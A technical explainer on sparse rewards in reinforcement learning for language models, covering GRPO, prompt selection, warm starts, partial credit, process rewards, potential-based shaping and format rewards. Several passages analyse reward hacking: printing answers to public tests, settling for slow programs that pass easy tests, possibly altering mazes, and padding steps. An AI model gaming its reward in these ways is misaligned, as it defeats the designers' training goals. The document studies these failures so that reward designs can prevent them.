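The easiest remedy is to train on prompts that the model sometimes solves. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) calculate the average absolute advantage for a prompt with success rate p and a large group. A share p of the rollouts has an advantage of size (1 − p)/σ, and the remaining 1 − p has one of size p/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average is 2√(p(1 − p)). This equals 1.0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.8 at 20%, 0.6 at 10% and 0.2 at 1%. The curve is fairly flat in the middle, so prompts across a broad range of difficulty provide nearly as much signal as those with a success rate of exactly 50%.

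Hübotter and colleagues selected prompts with an estimated success rate between 20% and 60%. Their initial estimates were Qwen3-8B's success rates on every question in their collection. After each batch, they replaced the estimates for its prompts with the observed results. They raised all other estimates if the batch's average reward was above one half and lowered them if it was below. When they trained a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, this selection improved both the training reward and the average score on three mathematics benchmarks. They add that it seems useful mainly when the data's difficulty doesn't suit the model.

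Selecting problems this way requires an initial round of sampling and some bookkeeping. It also removes the hardest problems, which may be the ones the designer cares about. They return to the training set only if practice on easier problems raises the model's success rate on the hard ones.

### Discarding unanimous groups and drawing new ones

DAPO, a training method from 2025, filters groups after scoring them. Its *dynamic sampling* discards every unanimous group and keeps generating new groups until the batch contains enough mixed ones. The replacements make the updates less noisy by keeping the number of useful groups in each batch constant. Discarding does little by itself, since unanimous groups have zero advantages.

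The number of extra rollouts depends on the share of groups that are mixed. If 44% are unanimous, as Bay and Yearick estimate for Big-Math with groups of eight, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts. At the 74% that Singh and colleagues measured, it takes 3.8 times as many. For prompts with a 1% success rate, the trainer would have to generate about 13 groups of eight to get a mixed one. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO's rule raised success on the hardest prompts faster per training step than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, but it generated 3.5 times as many rollouts, so the result doesn't show that resampling is the best use of a fixed budget.

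Dynamic sampling works well when a reasonable number of groups in the dataset contain both successes and failures. It does not create successes on prompts the model never solves, and most of its extra computation goes to the prompts least likely to yield a mixed group. Selecting prompts by difficulty first greatly reduces that computation.

### Larger groups

Sampling more rollouts per prompt raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for its average update to approach that of an unlimited group. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, 11 rollouts give 95% of the full update. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, that takes 69 rollouts, and eight give only 54%. Using the same group size for every prompt is therefore wasteful. A trainer could start with eight rollouts and add more only where all eight fail.

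Small groups also underestimate the advantage of a correct rollout on a hard prompt. Suppose the true success rate is 1%. A mixed group of eight contains at least one correct rollout, so its observed success rate is at least 12.5%. A single correct rollout in that group gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas the true success rate would give about +9.95. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that mixed groups have this bias on hard prompts, and that it shrinks as groups get larger. The title overstates the finding a little because, as the paper acknowledges, the group average is unbiased over all groups, and the bias appears only when one looks at the mixed groups alone.

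For very hard prompts, the total number of rollouts matters more than how the trainer divides them into groups. One group of 64 rollouts on a prompt with a 1% success rate has a 47% chance of being mixed. Splitting the 64 rollouts into groups of eight on eight such prompts produces 0.62 mixed groups on average. Larger groups make most sense when the training set is small or when particular prompts are important.

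The experimental evidence for using more rollouts or larger batches is weak. In *Learning from Failures*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) doubled the rollouts per prompt from 8 to 16. The average score of Qwen3-4B on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 59.8 to 61.1, but the average of an 8-billion-parameter coding model fell from 52.8 to 50.1. Doubling the number of prompts per batch instead, which also doubles the generation compute, left both averages almost unchanged.

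### Supervised warm start

If the model almost never succeeds, a designer can first fine-tune it on correct solutions written by people or by a stronger model, so that reinforcement learning starts from a higher success rate. Hou and colleagues tested this on two long tasks, repairing real software (measured on SWE-bench Verified) and answering research questions by searching documents (measured on BrowseComp-Plus). A stronger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, attempted each of the 3,200 training tasks once, and the researchers fine-tuned on the attempts that passed the check. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs for each trained model. The last two rows show methods described below.

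| Training | Qwen3-8B, software | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, software | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| GRPO only | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 21.5 | 24.2 | 57.9 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |
| GRPO with full solutions for failed groups (ReLIFT) | 19.7 | 23.5 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| GRPO with short spliced segments (SPLICE) | 25.7 | 29.3 | 61.2 | 50.7 |

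The warm start added 1.5 to 8.5 points to what GRPO achieved alone, and the gains were largest for the model that began with the lower success rate. Much of the benefit comes from the weaker model learning from a stronger one, rather than from having more mixed groups, because fine-tuning without any reinforcement learning beat GRPO in three of the four settings. The warm start also took the longest to run of the methods compared, because the large model had to attempt every task in full.

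A warm start that is too short can lower accuracy. Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a reasoning model's solutions to the same problems they then tested it on. Accuracy first fell to nearly zero and took hundreds of steps to begin rising. Meanwhile, the model copied surface habits of the solutions, such as repeating "actually". Longer fine-tuning of the same starting model on similar solutions is known to give good results, so it is sensible to measure the success rate again before switching to reinforcement learning.

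### Hints and spliced guidance when every rollout fails

A warm start gives help on every task, including those the model can already do. Other methods give help only where all the rollouts in a group have failed. The simplest put a hint, or the opening steps of a known solution, in the prompt and train the model on what it writes after that. The verifier and the reward stay the same, but the model succeeds more often because part of the work is already done. The designer eventually has to remove the hints, or at least test without them, because the model won't have them once it is deployed. ReLIFT, in the table above, instead gets a complete solution from a stronger model and fine-tunes on it if it passes the check.

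SPLICE, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, asks for much less. For each group in which every rollout fails, it works as follows:

1. The stronger model reads one failed attempt, with the verifier's feedback, and picks a point at which to intervene.
2. It writes three alternative segments from that point, each at most 30% as long as an average attempt.
3. The model in training takes over after each segment and tries three times to finish the task.
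4. The trainer discards any segment that never led to a success, and fine-tunes the model on the rest, giving more weight to segments that succeeded more often.

In one example, the task was to fix an error that occurred when a program saved an empty array. The first segment led to success in none of the three continuations, the second in one and the third in all three. SPLICE dropped the first segment and gave the second a weight of 0.12 and the third 0.88.

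SPLICE beat GRPO alone by 2.8 to 9.8 points. Its lead over the warm start was only 1.3 to 2.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.7 across the three runs, so this comparison is less certain. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with SPLICE solved 18.9% of the software tasks that the starting model had failed, compared with 8.1% after GRPO alone. Testing the segments seems important, because when the researchers trained on a single segment without checking whether it helped, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 25.7 to 21.2.

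SPLICE also partly addresses the problem of giving one score to thousands of tokens, because it trains on a short segment whose effect it has measured. But it needs a stronger model, a way to restart a task from the middle, and up to nine extra continuations for each failed group. Only 31% of the interventions produced a success.

### Learning from corrected failures

A designer without a stronger model can use the model's own failures. CIPO, a method from Ren and colleagues, puts a problem and one of the model's earlier wrong answers into a new prompt and samples eight corrections. The verifier scores these as usual, and GRPO trains on them alongside the ordinary groups. A response that went wrong only in the last line is easier to repair than one that misunderstood the problem, so near misses tend to produce more successes, which recovers some of the information lost in a score of 0.

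Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4 on the six mathematics benchmarks with CIPO and 59.8 with GRPO. But CIPO generates twice as many rollouts, so the fairer comparison is with GRPO at 16 rollouts per prompt, which scored 61.1. On code, CIPO scored 54.3 and the best GRPO run scored 52.8.

CIPO prioritizes problems of medium difficulty, so part of the gain may come from the choice of prompts. It also shows the model some of its own correct answers and subtracts a penalty if the model then gives a wrong one, so the reward does change somewhat. On a problem far beyond its ability, the model will fail at corrections as well as first attempts.

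A separate critic can also comment on the failure before the model tries again. Singh and colleagues found that comments from a fixed critic raised accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 from 36.6% to 39.6%, and that training the critic together with the model raised it to 46.6%. The model had a critic and a second attempt in both cases, so these figures don't show how much better it became at solving problems unaided.

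### Giving less weight to negative updates

On hard prompts, negative advantages greatly outnumber positive ones. At a success rate of 10% with eight rollouts per group, 10% of rollouts get a positive advantage, 47% get a negative one and 43% get zero. In *HPO*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) argue that the many failures can dominate the update and suppress reasoning that was partly useful, so they multiply negative advantages by a factor α between 0 and 1. The number of negative advantages is a weak argument for this by itself, because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the case for the method rests on its experiments.

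The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to diagnose faults in 5G networks. Ordinary GRPO reached a final reward of 0.73. With α = 1, which keeps negative advantages at full weight but includes the method's other changes to normalisation, the reward was 0.72. It rose to 0.83 at α = 0.6. At α = 0, where the model learned only from its successes, the reward was 0.71 and the average response shrank to 16 tokens, which suggests the model had stopped reasoning and begun to guess. A version that sets α from the ratio of positive to negative advantages in each batch reached 0.84 without tuning.

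Results on an arithmetic puzzle were less consistent. On its harder form, the adaptive version took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.54 after 200 steps, against 0.40 for GRPO, but both reached 0.58 after 1,000 steps. The advantage lasted for a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 0.65 with the adaptive version and 0.58 with GRPO. The method takes almost no extra work to try. It makes better use of mixed groups but has no effect on unanimous ones, so it can't help a run in which nearly every group fails.

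### When the reward itself has to change

No experiment compares all these remedies on the same task, so any rule for choosing among them involves some judgement. The most useful test is whether the model can reach a verified success at a reasonable cost, alone or with temporary help:

- If at least half of the groups are mixed, keep the reward, select prompts by difficulty and replace unanimous groups.
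- If successes are rare but do occur, spend more rollouts on the hard prompts, train on corrections of failed answers, or begin with easier problems.
- If several hundred attempts at a typical prompt produce no success, but correct solutions or a stronger model are available, use a warm start, hints or spliced segments.
- If none of this produces successes, change the task or the reward.

A run with a low starting success rate does not necessarily belong in the last category. In Hou and colleagues' software experiment, GRPO alone raised the success rate from 0.5% to 10.9% on 1,087 training tasks of medium difficulty, and from 0.2% to 6.4% on 1,771 hard ones. Occasional successes and practice on other tasks were evidently enough for learning to begin.

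The reward also has to change when every answer in a group is right but the responses still fall short of what the designer wants. This happened when Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the decision in their access-policy task. More sampling cannot help in this case.

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward for problems where final answers are seldom right. When fewer than half of eight rollouts solve a problem, the method puts a series of simpler questions before it and gives partial credit for answering them correctly in order. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9% on four benchmarks after this training, compared with 55.8% after GRPO that rewarded only the final answer. The simpler questions also act as hints, so the credit for answering them may account for only part of the gain. But the program checks every one of those answers, so this change is safer than a bonus for format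 or length.

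## Partial credit and rewards for intermediate steps

A correctness reward can measure how close a wrong answer came, or how far a response got before its first mistake, instead of giving every wrong answer 0. Two wrong rollouts can then earn different scores, so a group in which every rollout fails can still produce an update. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends graded rewards for this reason. In one of Verma's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics with a reward of 1 or 0, and about 70% of the training steps produced no gradient. It is hard to find a score that rises only when the model gets closer to solving the task.

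### Ways to grade an answer

For code, the usual graded score is the share of tests passed. A program that passes seven of ten tests earns 0.7.

For short factual answers, designers often use F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, and

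F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "7 March 1876" and the model answers "10 March 1876", the answer is wrong, but two of the three words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

For tasks with a known sequence of moves, the score can be the number of correct moves before the first mistake, divided by the total number of moves. A path of ten moves with its first mistake at the seventh scores 0.6, even if the last three moves match the reference.

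Verma judges partial-credit scores by how close they are to the real goal. When the task is to locate an object in a picture, the overlap between the predicted and true regions is almost the goal itself, so the model has little room to game the score. F1 is a looser measure. When Verma trained a search agent on F1, its F1 stayed at 0.50 while its exact matches fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Partial credit is harder to assign for numerical answers. Chen, in a report for a Stanford course, gives a bonus for results close to the target in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. But the size of the error doesn't show how close the formula is to being right. With the numbers 50 and 2 and a target of 100, the formula 50 + 2 misses by 48 but has only one wrong operator. In a longer puzzle, a formula that misses by 1 may need a completely different combination.

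### One group of rollouts, scored both ways

Suppose a programming problem has ten tests and none of eight rollouts passes them all. An all-or-nothing reward gives every rollout 0, so every advantage is zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the mean might be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.19, as in this example:

| Tests passed | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 |
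| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | +0.77 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 | +1.81 |

This update helps if the programs that pass more tests are closer to a full solution, but they may not be. Suppose eight of the ten tests use small inputs, which a slow program can handle, and the other two require a fast algorithm. In seven rollouts, the model writes the slow program, which passes eight tests. In the last rollout, it tries the fast algorithm but makes a small mistake, and the program passes three. Each slow program gets an advantage of +0.38, and the attempt at the fast algorithm gets −2.65. A group with seven fully correct rollouts and one wrong one has the same advantages, because GRPO's rescaling removes the difference between a reward of 0.8 and a reward of 1.

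More sampling would not correct this. Let q be the probability that an attempt at the fast algorithm works. A working attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns 0.3, so the average reward is 0.3 + 0.7q. The slow program always earns 0.8. The fast algorithm therefore has the higher average reward only if q is above 71%, and the model can't easily reach that rate while training discourages the attempts. With an all-or-nothing reward, the fast algorithm has the higher average at any q above zero. Once all eight rollouts contain the slow program, they all receive the same reward of 0.8 and the problem stops contributing to training.

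This is less of a problem when the group includes a full solution. In a group with six slow programs, one failed attempt at the fast algorithm and one success, the success gets +1.27, but each slow program still gets +0.20. An all-or-nothing reward would give the success +2.65 and each slow program −0.38.

Some graded rewards give credit for much easier things than passing tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output. The remaining 0.4 is proportional to the tests passed. The scheme is meant to discourage programs that crash or print nothing, but a one-line program that prints 0 gets at least 0.6 on every problem, while a serious attempt that crashes on its last line gets 0.2.

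### Exact match and path precision in video mazes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, compared an exact reward with a graded one on an unusual task. Their model receives a picture of a maze and generates a video of a ball moving through it. A tracking program extracts the ball's path and compares it with the best path. The exact-match reward is 1 only if every step agrees, and path precision is the correct-prefix score. They also measured fidelity, which is how much of the maze stays unchanged from frame to frame, because a model can otherwise "solve" a maze by removing a wall. The full reward was

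0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × path precision + 0.2 × fidelity

The researchers started from a 5-billion-parameter video model that had already learned from videos of solved mazes, and trained it with a version of GRPO that used groups of eight. These are their results on regular mazes, in percent:

| Training | Exact match | Reached the goal | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 33.3 | 76.4 | 60.6 |
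| Then exact match as the reward | 58.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Then path precision and exact match | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Then a vision-language model as judge | 11.1 | 55.6 | 42.4 |

Liu and colleagues write that exact match alone brought "limited improvement" because most samples earned no reward, but in their own results it added 25.0 points, and path precision added only another 2.8. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 mazes, in which case the 2.8-point gain is two mazes. Average path precision was slightly higher in the run that didn't reward it. Liu and colleagues also say that path precision alone beat the sparse rewards, but they give no figure.

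The reward was probably not very sparse. If the model solved every maze 33% of the time, 96% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures (fewer in practice, since some mazes are harder than others). Partial credit also failed with a model that almost never succeeds, where it should matter more. It did not replace the initial fine-tuning on this task, since the model trained without that step matched the best path on 0.0% of mazes and had a path precision of 4.0%.

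The fidelity component may also have been too small. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, exact match rose from 4.2% to 30.6% while fidelity fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. That fall lowers the reward by about 0.04 points, whereas matching the whole path adds 0.3 for exact match alone. The researchers do not settle on a cause, but the model may have been altering the maze to earn the larger rewards.

### The case for all-or-nothing tests

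DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model from April 2025, was trained without partial credit: a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test in a sample and 0 otherwise. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepCoder* that a reward of K/N for passing K of N tests may lead the model to print the answers to public tests or settle for programs that handle only simple cases. For problems with many tests, they sampled the 15 with the longest inputs, which a slow program is most likely to fail. They also removed problems with fewer than five tests because models tended to memorise the answers.

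The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, rose from 53.0% to 60.6%. This shows that a strict reward can work, but Luo and colleagues report no run with partial credit that would test their objections to it. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* similarly gives a reward of 1 for passing every test and −1 for a wrong answer. After GRPO's rescaling, those two values have the same effect as 1 and 0.

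### A direct comparison on code

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 3,521 Python problems for 768 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, changing only the reward between runs. They also repeated one comparison with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of 403 test problems that the models solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

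| Model and algorithm | Single attempt, all-or-nothing | Single attempt, share of tests | One of 16, all-or-nothing | One of 16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

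On single attempts, partial credit made almost no difference in three of the four settings and lowered scores in the other. With 16 attempts, it scored about 2 points lower in all four. It sped up early learning in the first setting, but the lead disappeared as training went on. It also didn't make new problems solvable. In the first setting, only 97 of the training problems were solved in one run but not the other, and each run solved about half of those.

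Li and colleagues first confirmed that partial credit had produced varied rewards. Of the groups with any variation, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. They then selected 392 problems on which every rollout in a group had failed, obtained a correct program for each from DeepSeek-R1, and measured how a single small GRPO update changed the probability of that program. The change was close to zero. When they added a correct solution to the group, the same kind of update made the correct program clearly more likely.

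Updates from individual rollouts pointed in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. To find out why, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if a small fix would probably make it correct, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow or was tailored to the tests. On 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds, the best-scoring harmful program beat the best-scoring helpful one. In one example, a slow method that relied on dividing enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it timed out, so it received a higher reward than a flawed version of the right algorithm.

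On 225 of the 392 problems, the update encouraged at least one harmful program and discouraged at least one helpful one. That count depends on the judge, and it fell to as low as 84 with stricter instructions or GPT-5.4 as the judge. The measurement also tracks only one correct program per problem, so it would miss progress toward a different correct solution.

Two refinements did no better. Giving harder tests more weight, an idea that Li and colleagues adapted from Xiaomi's MiMo model, solved 40.4% of the problems in a single attempt. Using the share of tests for the first 256 steps and the all-or-nothing reward for the rest solved 40.6%, exactly what the all-or-nothing reward achieved alone. (DELTA, an earlier method, uses such a warm-up to learn new algorithms on synthetic tasks.)

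These results cover contest-style Python problems and models that could already solve some of them. In that setting, the all-or-nothing reward is the better default. For a model that passes no complete test suite, a short phase of partial credit is reasonable to try, as long as the designer also tracks the rate of full solutions. If the share of passed tests rises while the rate of full solutions stays flat, the model is collecting credit for the easy tests.

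### Three ways to reward steps

A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps, so that training can treat a sound step and a mistake in the same response differently.

A *process reward model* is a learned model that scores intermediate steps, usually after training on labelled examples. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as costly, data-hungry and prone to misalignment. PRIME, a 2025 method that Li and colleagues discuss, reduces the labelling cost by learning step scores from final outcomes. But language models can exploit process reward models just as they exploit other learned reward models.

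How a designer combines the step scores can also encourage gaming. If the reward is their sum, the model earns more by writing more steps. Averaging only partly prevents this. A solution with four sound steps and a fatal fifth averages 0.8, and adding five trivial but sound steps raises the average to 0.9. Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the incentive to add steps, because extra steps can't raise the minimum.

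A general language model can also judge steps without special training. In the last stage of SCOPE-RL, Liu and colleagues had a fixed model label each step of the correct responses as useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking or wrong. The reward was higher when a larger share of the steps was useful and, to a lesser extent, when there were fewer steps. Wrong answers received no reward. After training on one set of problems, average accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.4% and average response length fell from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. On another set, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.8% and responses became 4% shorter.

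Where steps have answers of their own, a program can check them. This is how SCOPE-RL gives credit for the simpler questions that it puts before a hard problem. If there are m such questions, the reward is

0.5 × (questions answered correctly before the first mistake) / m, plus 0.5 if every answer, including the final one, is right

If the model gets the third of four questions wrong, the reward is 0.25 regardless of its later answers, so the model gains nothing by guessing them. The drawback is that a response loses most of its reward if it solves the main problem by another route but gets one of the simpler questions wrong. This form of partial credit seems safer than counting tests, because each question covers something the solution needs, whereas a program can pass a test with a method that cannot solve the full problem. Verma likewise advises rewarding only steps that a program can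 check independently.

A program can also confirm that a step happened without establishing that it was useful. Lofwall, in another Stanford course report, demonstrated this on a small scale in code repair. A network of about 7,000 parameters chose actions such as running the tests or stopping, and received a hand-designed reward at intermediate steps. The network solved no held-out problems in any of five runs. It ran the tests on 31% of its actions, compared with 8% for a controller whose reward took costs into account. It also chose to stop on 4% of its actions instead of 19%, and took 14.5 steps per episode instead of 5.2. The network was tiny and not a language model, so the experiment shows only that this failure is possible.

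The remaining approach is to estimate the chance of success before and after each step and to reward the difference. One way is to sample completions from both points. If two of ten succeed before the step and six of ten after it, the step earns 0.4. This requires many extra rollouts. A cheaper method, which Yoon and colleagues take from earlier work on text-only reasoning, uses the model's own log-probability of the known right answer:

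gain of step k = log-probability after step k − log-probability before it

If the probability of the right answer goes from 0.1 to 0.2, back to 0.1 and then to 0.4, the gains in log probability are +0.69, −0.69 and +1.39. The first two cancel, so the total is the same as if the probability had gone straight from 0.1 to 0.4. But the gain doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is valid. A lucky guess stated early can raise the probability of the right answer as much as a sound derivation.

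Yoon and colleagues also found that, on questions about images, putting all the gains on one scale distorted the scores of steps that describe the image. In a sample of responses, about 31% of the steps were descriptive and 69% reasoned in text. Their method, PDCR, identifies the descriptive steps by how much less likely they become when a blank image replaces the real one, then scales the gains for the two types separately. The researchers report better results than with a common scale or with a reward for the final answer alone.

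### Potential-based shaping

Step rewards are risky when a model can collect them repeatedly. For example, a coding agent that earns 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass can break and repair the same test indefinitely to collect more reward. Deducting 0.1 whenever a passing test starts to fail would cancel the gain.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer chooses a function Φ, called the *potential*, that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and Φ might estimate the chance of reaching a right answer from there. The bonus for a step from state s to state s′ is

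γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. With γ = 1, every reward counts equally and the bonus is simply the change in potential. Over a response with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential of every finished response to zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. The bonus then changes the total reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy (way of responding) is best. The same holds from any intermediate state s, where all continuations lose the same Φ(s).

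This result requires the final potential to be zero. If Φ is the share of tests passed and the potential keeps its value at the end, the bonuses add up to the final share minus the initial share. This reintroduces partial credit, along with the incentive to write the slow program. With a final potential of zero, the last step subtracts all the bonuses the response has accumulated.

### Why the bonus vanishes in ordinary GRPO

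Consider two rollouts for the same prompt, each with three steps, where Φ is an estimate of the chance of success:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at the start and after each step | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0 |
| Bonus for each step | +0.3, +0.4, −0.9 | +0.2, −0.3, −0.1 |
| Sum of the bonuses | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Correctness reward plus bonuses | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Total reward from each step onward | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.2, −0.4, −0.1 |

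Ordinary GRPO uses one total per rollout. With shaping, the total is 0.8 for a correct rollout and −0.2 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and 0. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant shift, so the advantages don't change. If every rollout is wrong, every total is −0.2 and every advantage is still zero. Potential-based shaping therefore doesn't help with sparse rewards when each response receives a single score.

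Assigning credit step by step can help. One way is to weight each step by the total reward from that step onward, as in the last row of the table. In the wrong rollout, the most negative weight, −0.4, goes to the second step, which reduced the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1. The potential acts as a baseline that varies from state to state, much like the value network in PPO. It doesn't change the average update over many samples, but a good estimate makes individual updates less noisy.

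A designer could instead weight the update for each step by that step's own bonus, adding the correctness reward at the last step. This gives more precise credit if Φ is accurate. But if Φ overrates certain steps, the updates will favour them. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns total reward and doesn't cover an algorithm that uses each bonus on its own. PDCR assigns credit step by step, but the model's confidence in the right answer doesn't return to zero at the end of a response. The gains in confidence therefore add up to different totals for different rollouts, so Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee doesn't apply.

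## Deciding whether to reward format

Partial credit and step rewards are meant to measure progress on the task, while a *format reward* scores the layout of a response, such as whether the answer is in a box or the reasoning is between tags. Computing a format reward takes little compute, but whether to use one depends mainly on what the format is for and how often the starting model already follows it.

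### What a format is for

The layout often helps the verifier find the answer, as when a mathematics verifier reads only what is inside a box.

A layout can also separate the reasoning from the answer, so an application can show one without the other. DeepSeek rewarded *DeepSeek-R1* for putting its reasoning between thinking tags, to make the reasoning easier to interpret and analyse.

In agent tasks, other software has to act on what the model writes. A search tool, for example, can run a query only if it can parse the call. The format rules can be detailed. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), a visual agent that uses tools to solve spatial problems has to write some reasoning before every action and put its final answer in tags. It gets no format credit if it uses tools but its response breaks off before the answer. A separate penalty takes off 3 points if the agent repeats a character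 50 times or more.

### Four ways to score it

A designer can leave format out of the reward, add a bonus for following it, impose a penalty for breaking it, or make it a requirement, so that a response in the wrong format earns nothing. DeepSeek chose a bonus:

reward = accuracy + format

Both parts had the same weight. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used the same formula, with each part either 0 or 1, to train a model with a trillion parameters. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tested a strict penalty. Any response that did not put its answer in the required format, such as a box, got −1, and all others got 1 or 0 for correctness. The four options give these rewards:

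| Response | Format left out | Equal-weight bonus | Strict penalty | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The second row assumes that the verifier can find an answer outside the prescribed format. If it can't, the response counts as wrong, and the format becomes a requirement whether or not the designer intended one.

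The options differ most when a model can solve problems but ignores the layout. Suppose three of eight rollouts give the right answer without a box, two give a wrong answer in a box, and three give a wrong answer without one. The advantages are:

| Response | Rollouts | Format left out | Equal-weight bonus | Strict penalty | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no box | 3 | +1.29 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
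| Wrong, in a box | 2 | −0.77 | +0.77 | +1.73 | 0 |
| Wrong, no box | 3 | −0.77 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |

With the equal-weight bonus, the update reinforces wrong answers in boxes as strongly as right answers outside them. With the strict penalty, it reinforces the wrong answers in boxes and makes the right answers outside them less likely. With the requirement, every rollout scores 0, so there is no update.

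A milder penalty adds −1 for a broken format to the correctness reward, so the four rewards in the first table become 1, 0, 0 and −1. Each is one point lower than with the equal-weight bonus, and GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the two schemes train the model identically. The strict penalty does more damage because it replaces the correctness reward.

### Strict boxes and weak base models

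Zeng and colleagues tested the strict penalty on two *base models*, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B often ignored the required format at first. Its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the penalty punishing many correct attempts, as in the group above.

Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy fell later in training and its reasoning became much shorter. This is harder to explain, because a penalty that no rollout incurs has no effect on the advantages. Long attempts may have hit the length limit more often before giving a boxed answer. These attempts would score worse than a wrong answer, so training would favour short ones.

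Base models still learned without any format reward. Zeng and colleagues trained ten of them on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, rewarding only correct answers, and all ten improved. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 40.3% to 55.2%. The researchers gave some of the weaker models simpler prompts because complex instructions had often made their training unstable.

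These results are stronger evidence against a strict penalty than against format rewards in general. DeepSeek's bonus never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one, and DeepSeek used a far larger base model, with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved greatly with the bonus, but this doesn't show that the bonus helped. If a model learns the tags early, every rollout soon earns the same format point, which then has no effect on the advantages.

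### Avoiding actions to protect the format point

A format reward can also discourage the behaviour the format is meant to support. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a sparse sample of frames. It can then request more frames from part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. Each turn must contain reasoning and an action, both in tags.

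He et al. first fine-tuned the model on 2,392 examples, so it had already learned the syntax. When they used a format reward in reinforcement learning, the model quickly stopped using most of its actions. They attribute this to the format reward being about as large as the accuracy reward. The model could safely earn the format reward by answering immediately, even with a guess, while every action risked a format error and a total reward of 0.

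An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an immediate answer always has the right format and is correct 30% of the time. An attempt that uses actions avoids format errors with probability f, and when it does, it is correct 55% of the time. With one point for format and one for accuracy, the immediate answer earns 1.3 points on average and the attempt with actions earns 1.55f, so using actions earns more only if f is above about 84%. With the accuracy reward alone, the averages are 0.3 and 0.55f, so f only has to be above about 55%.

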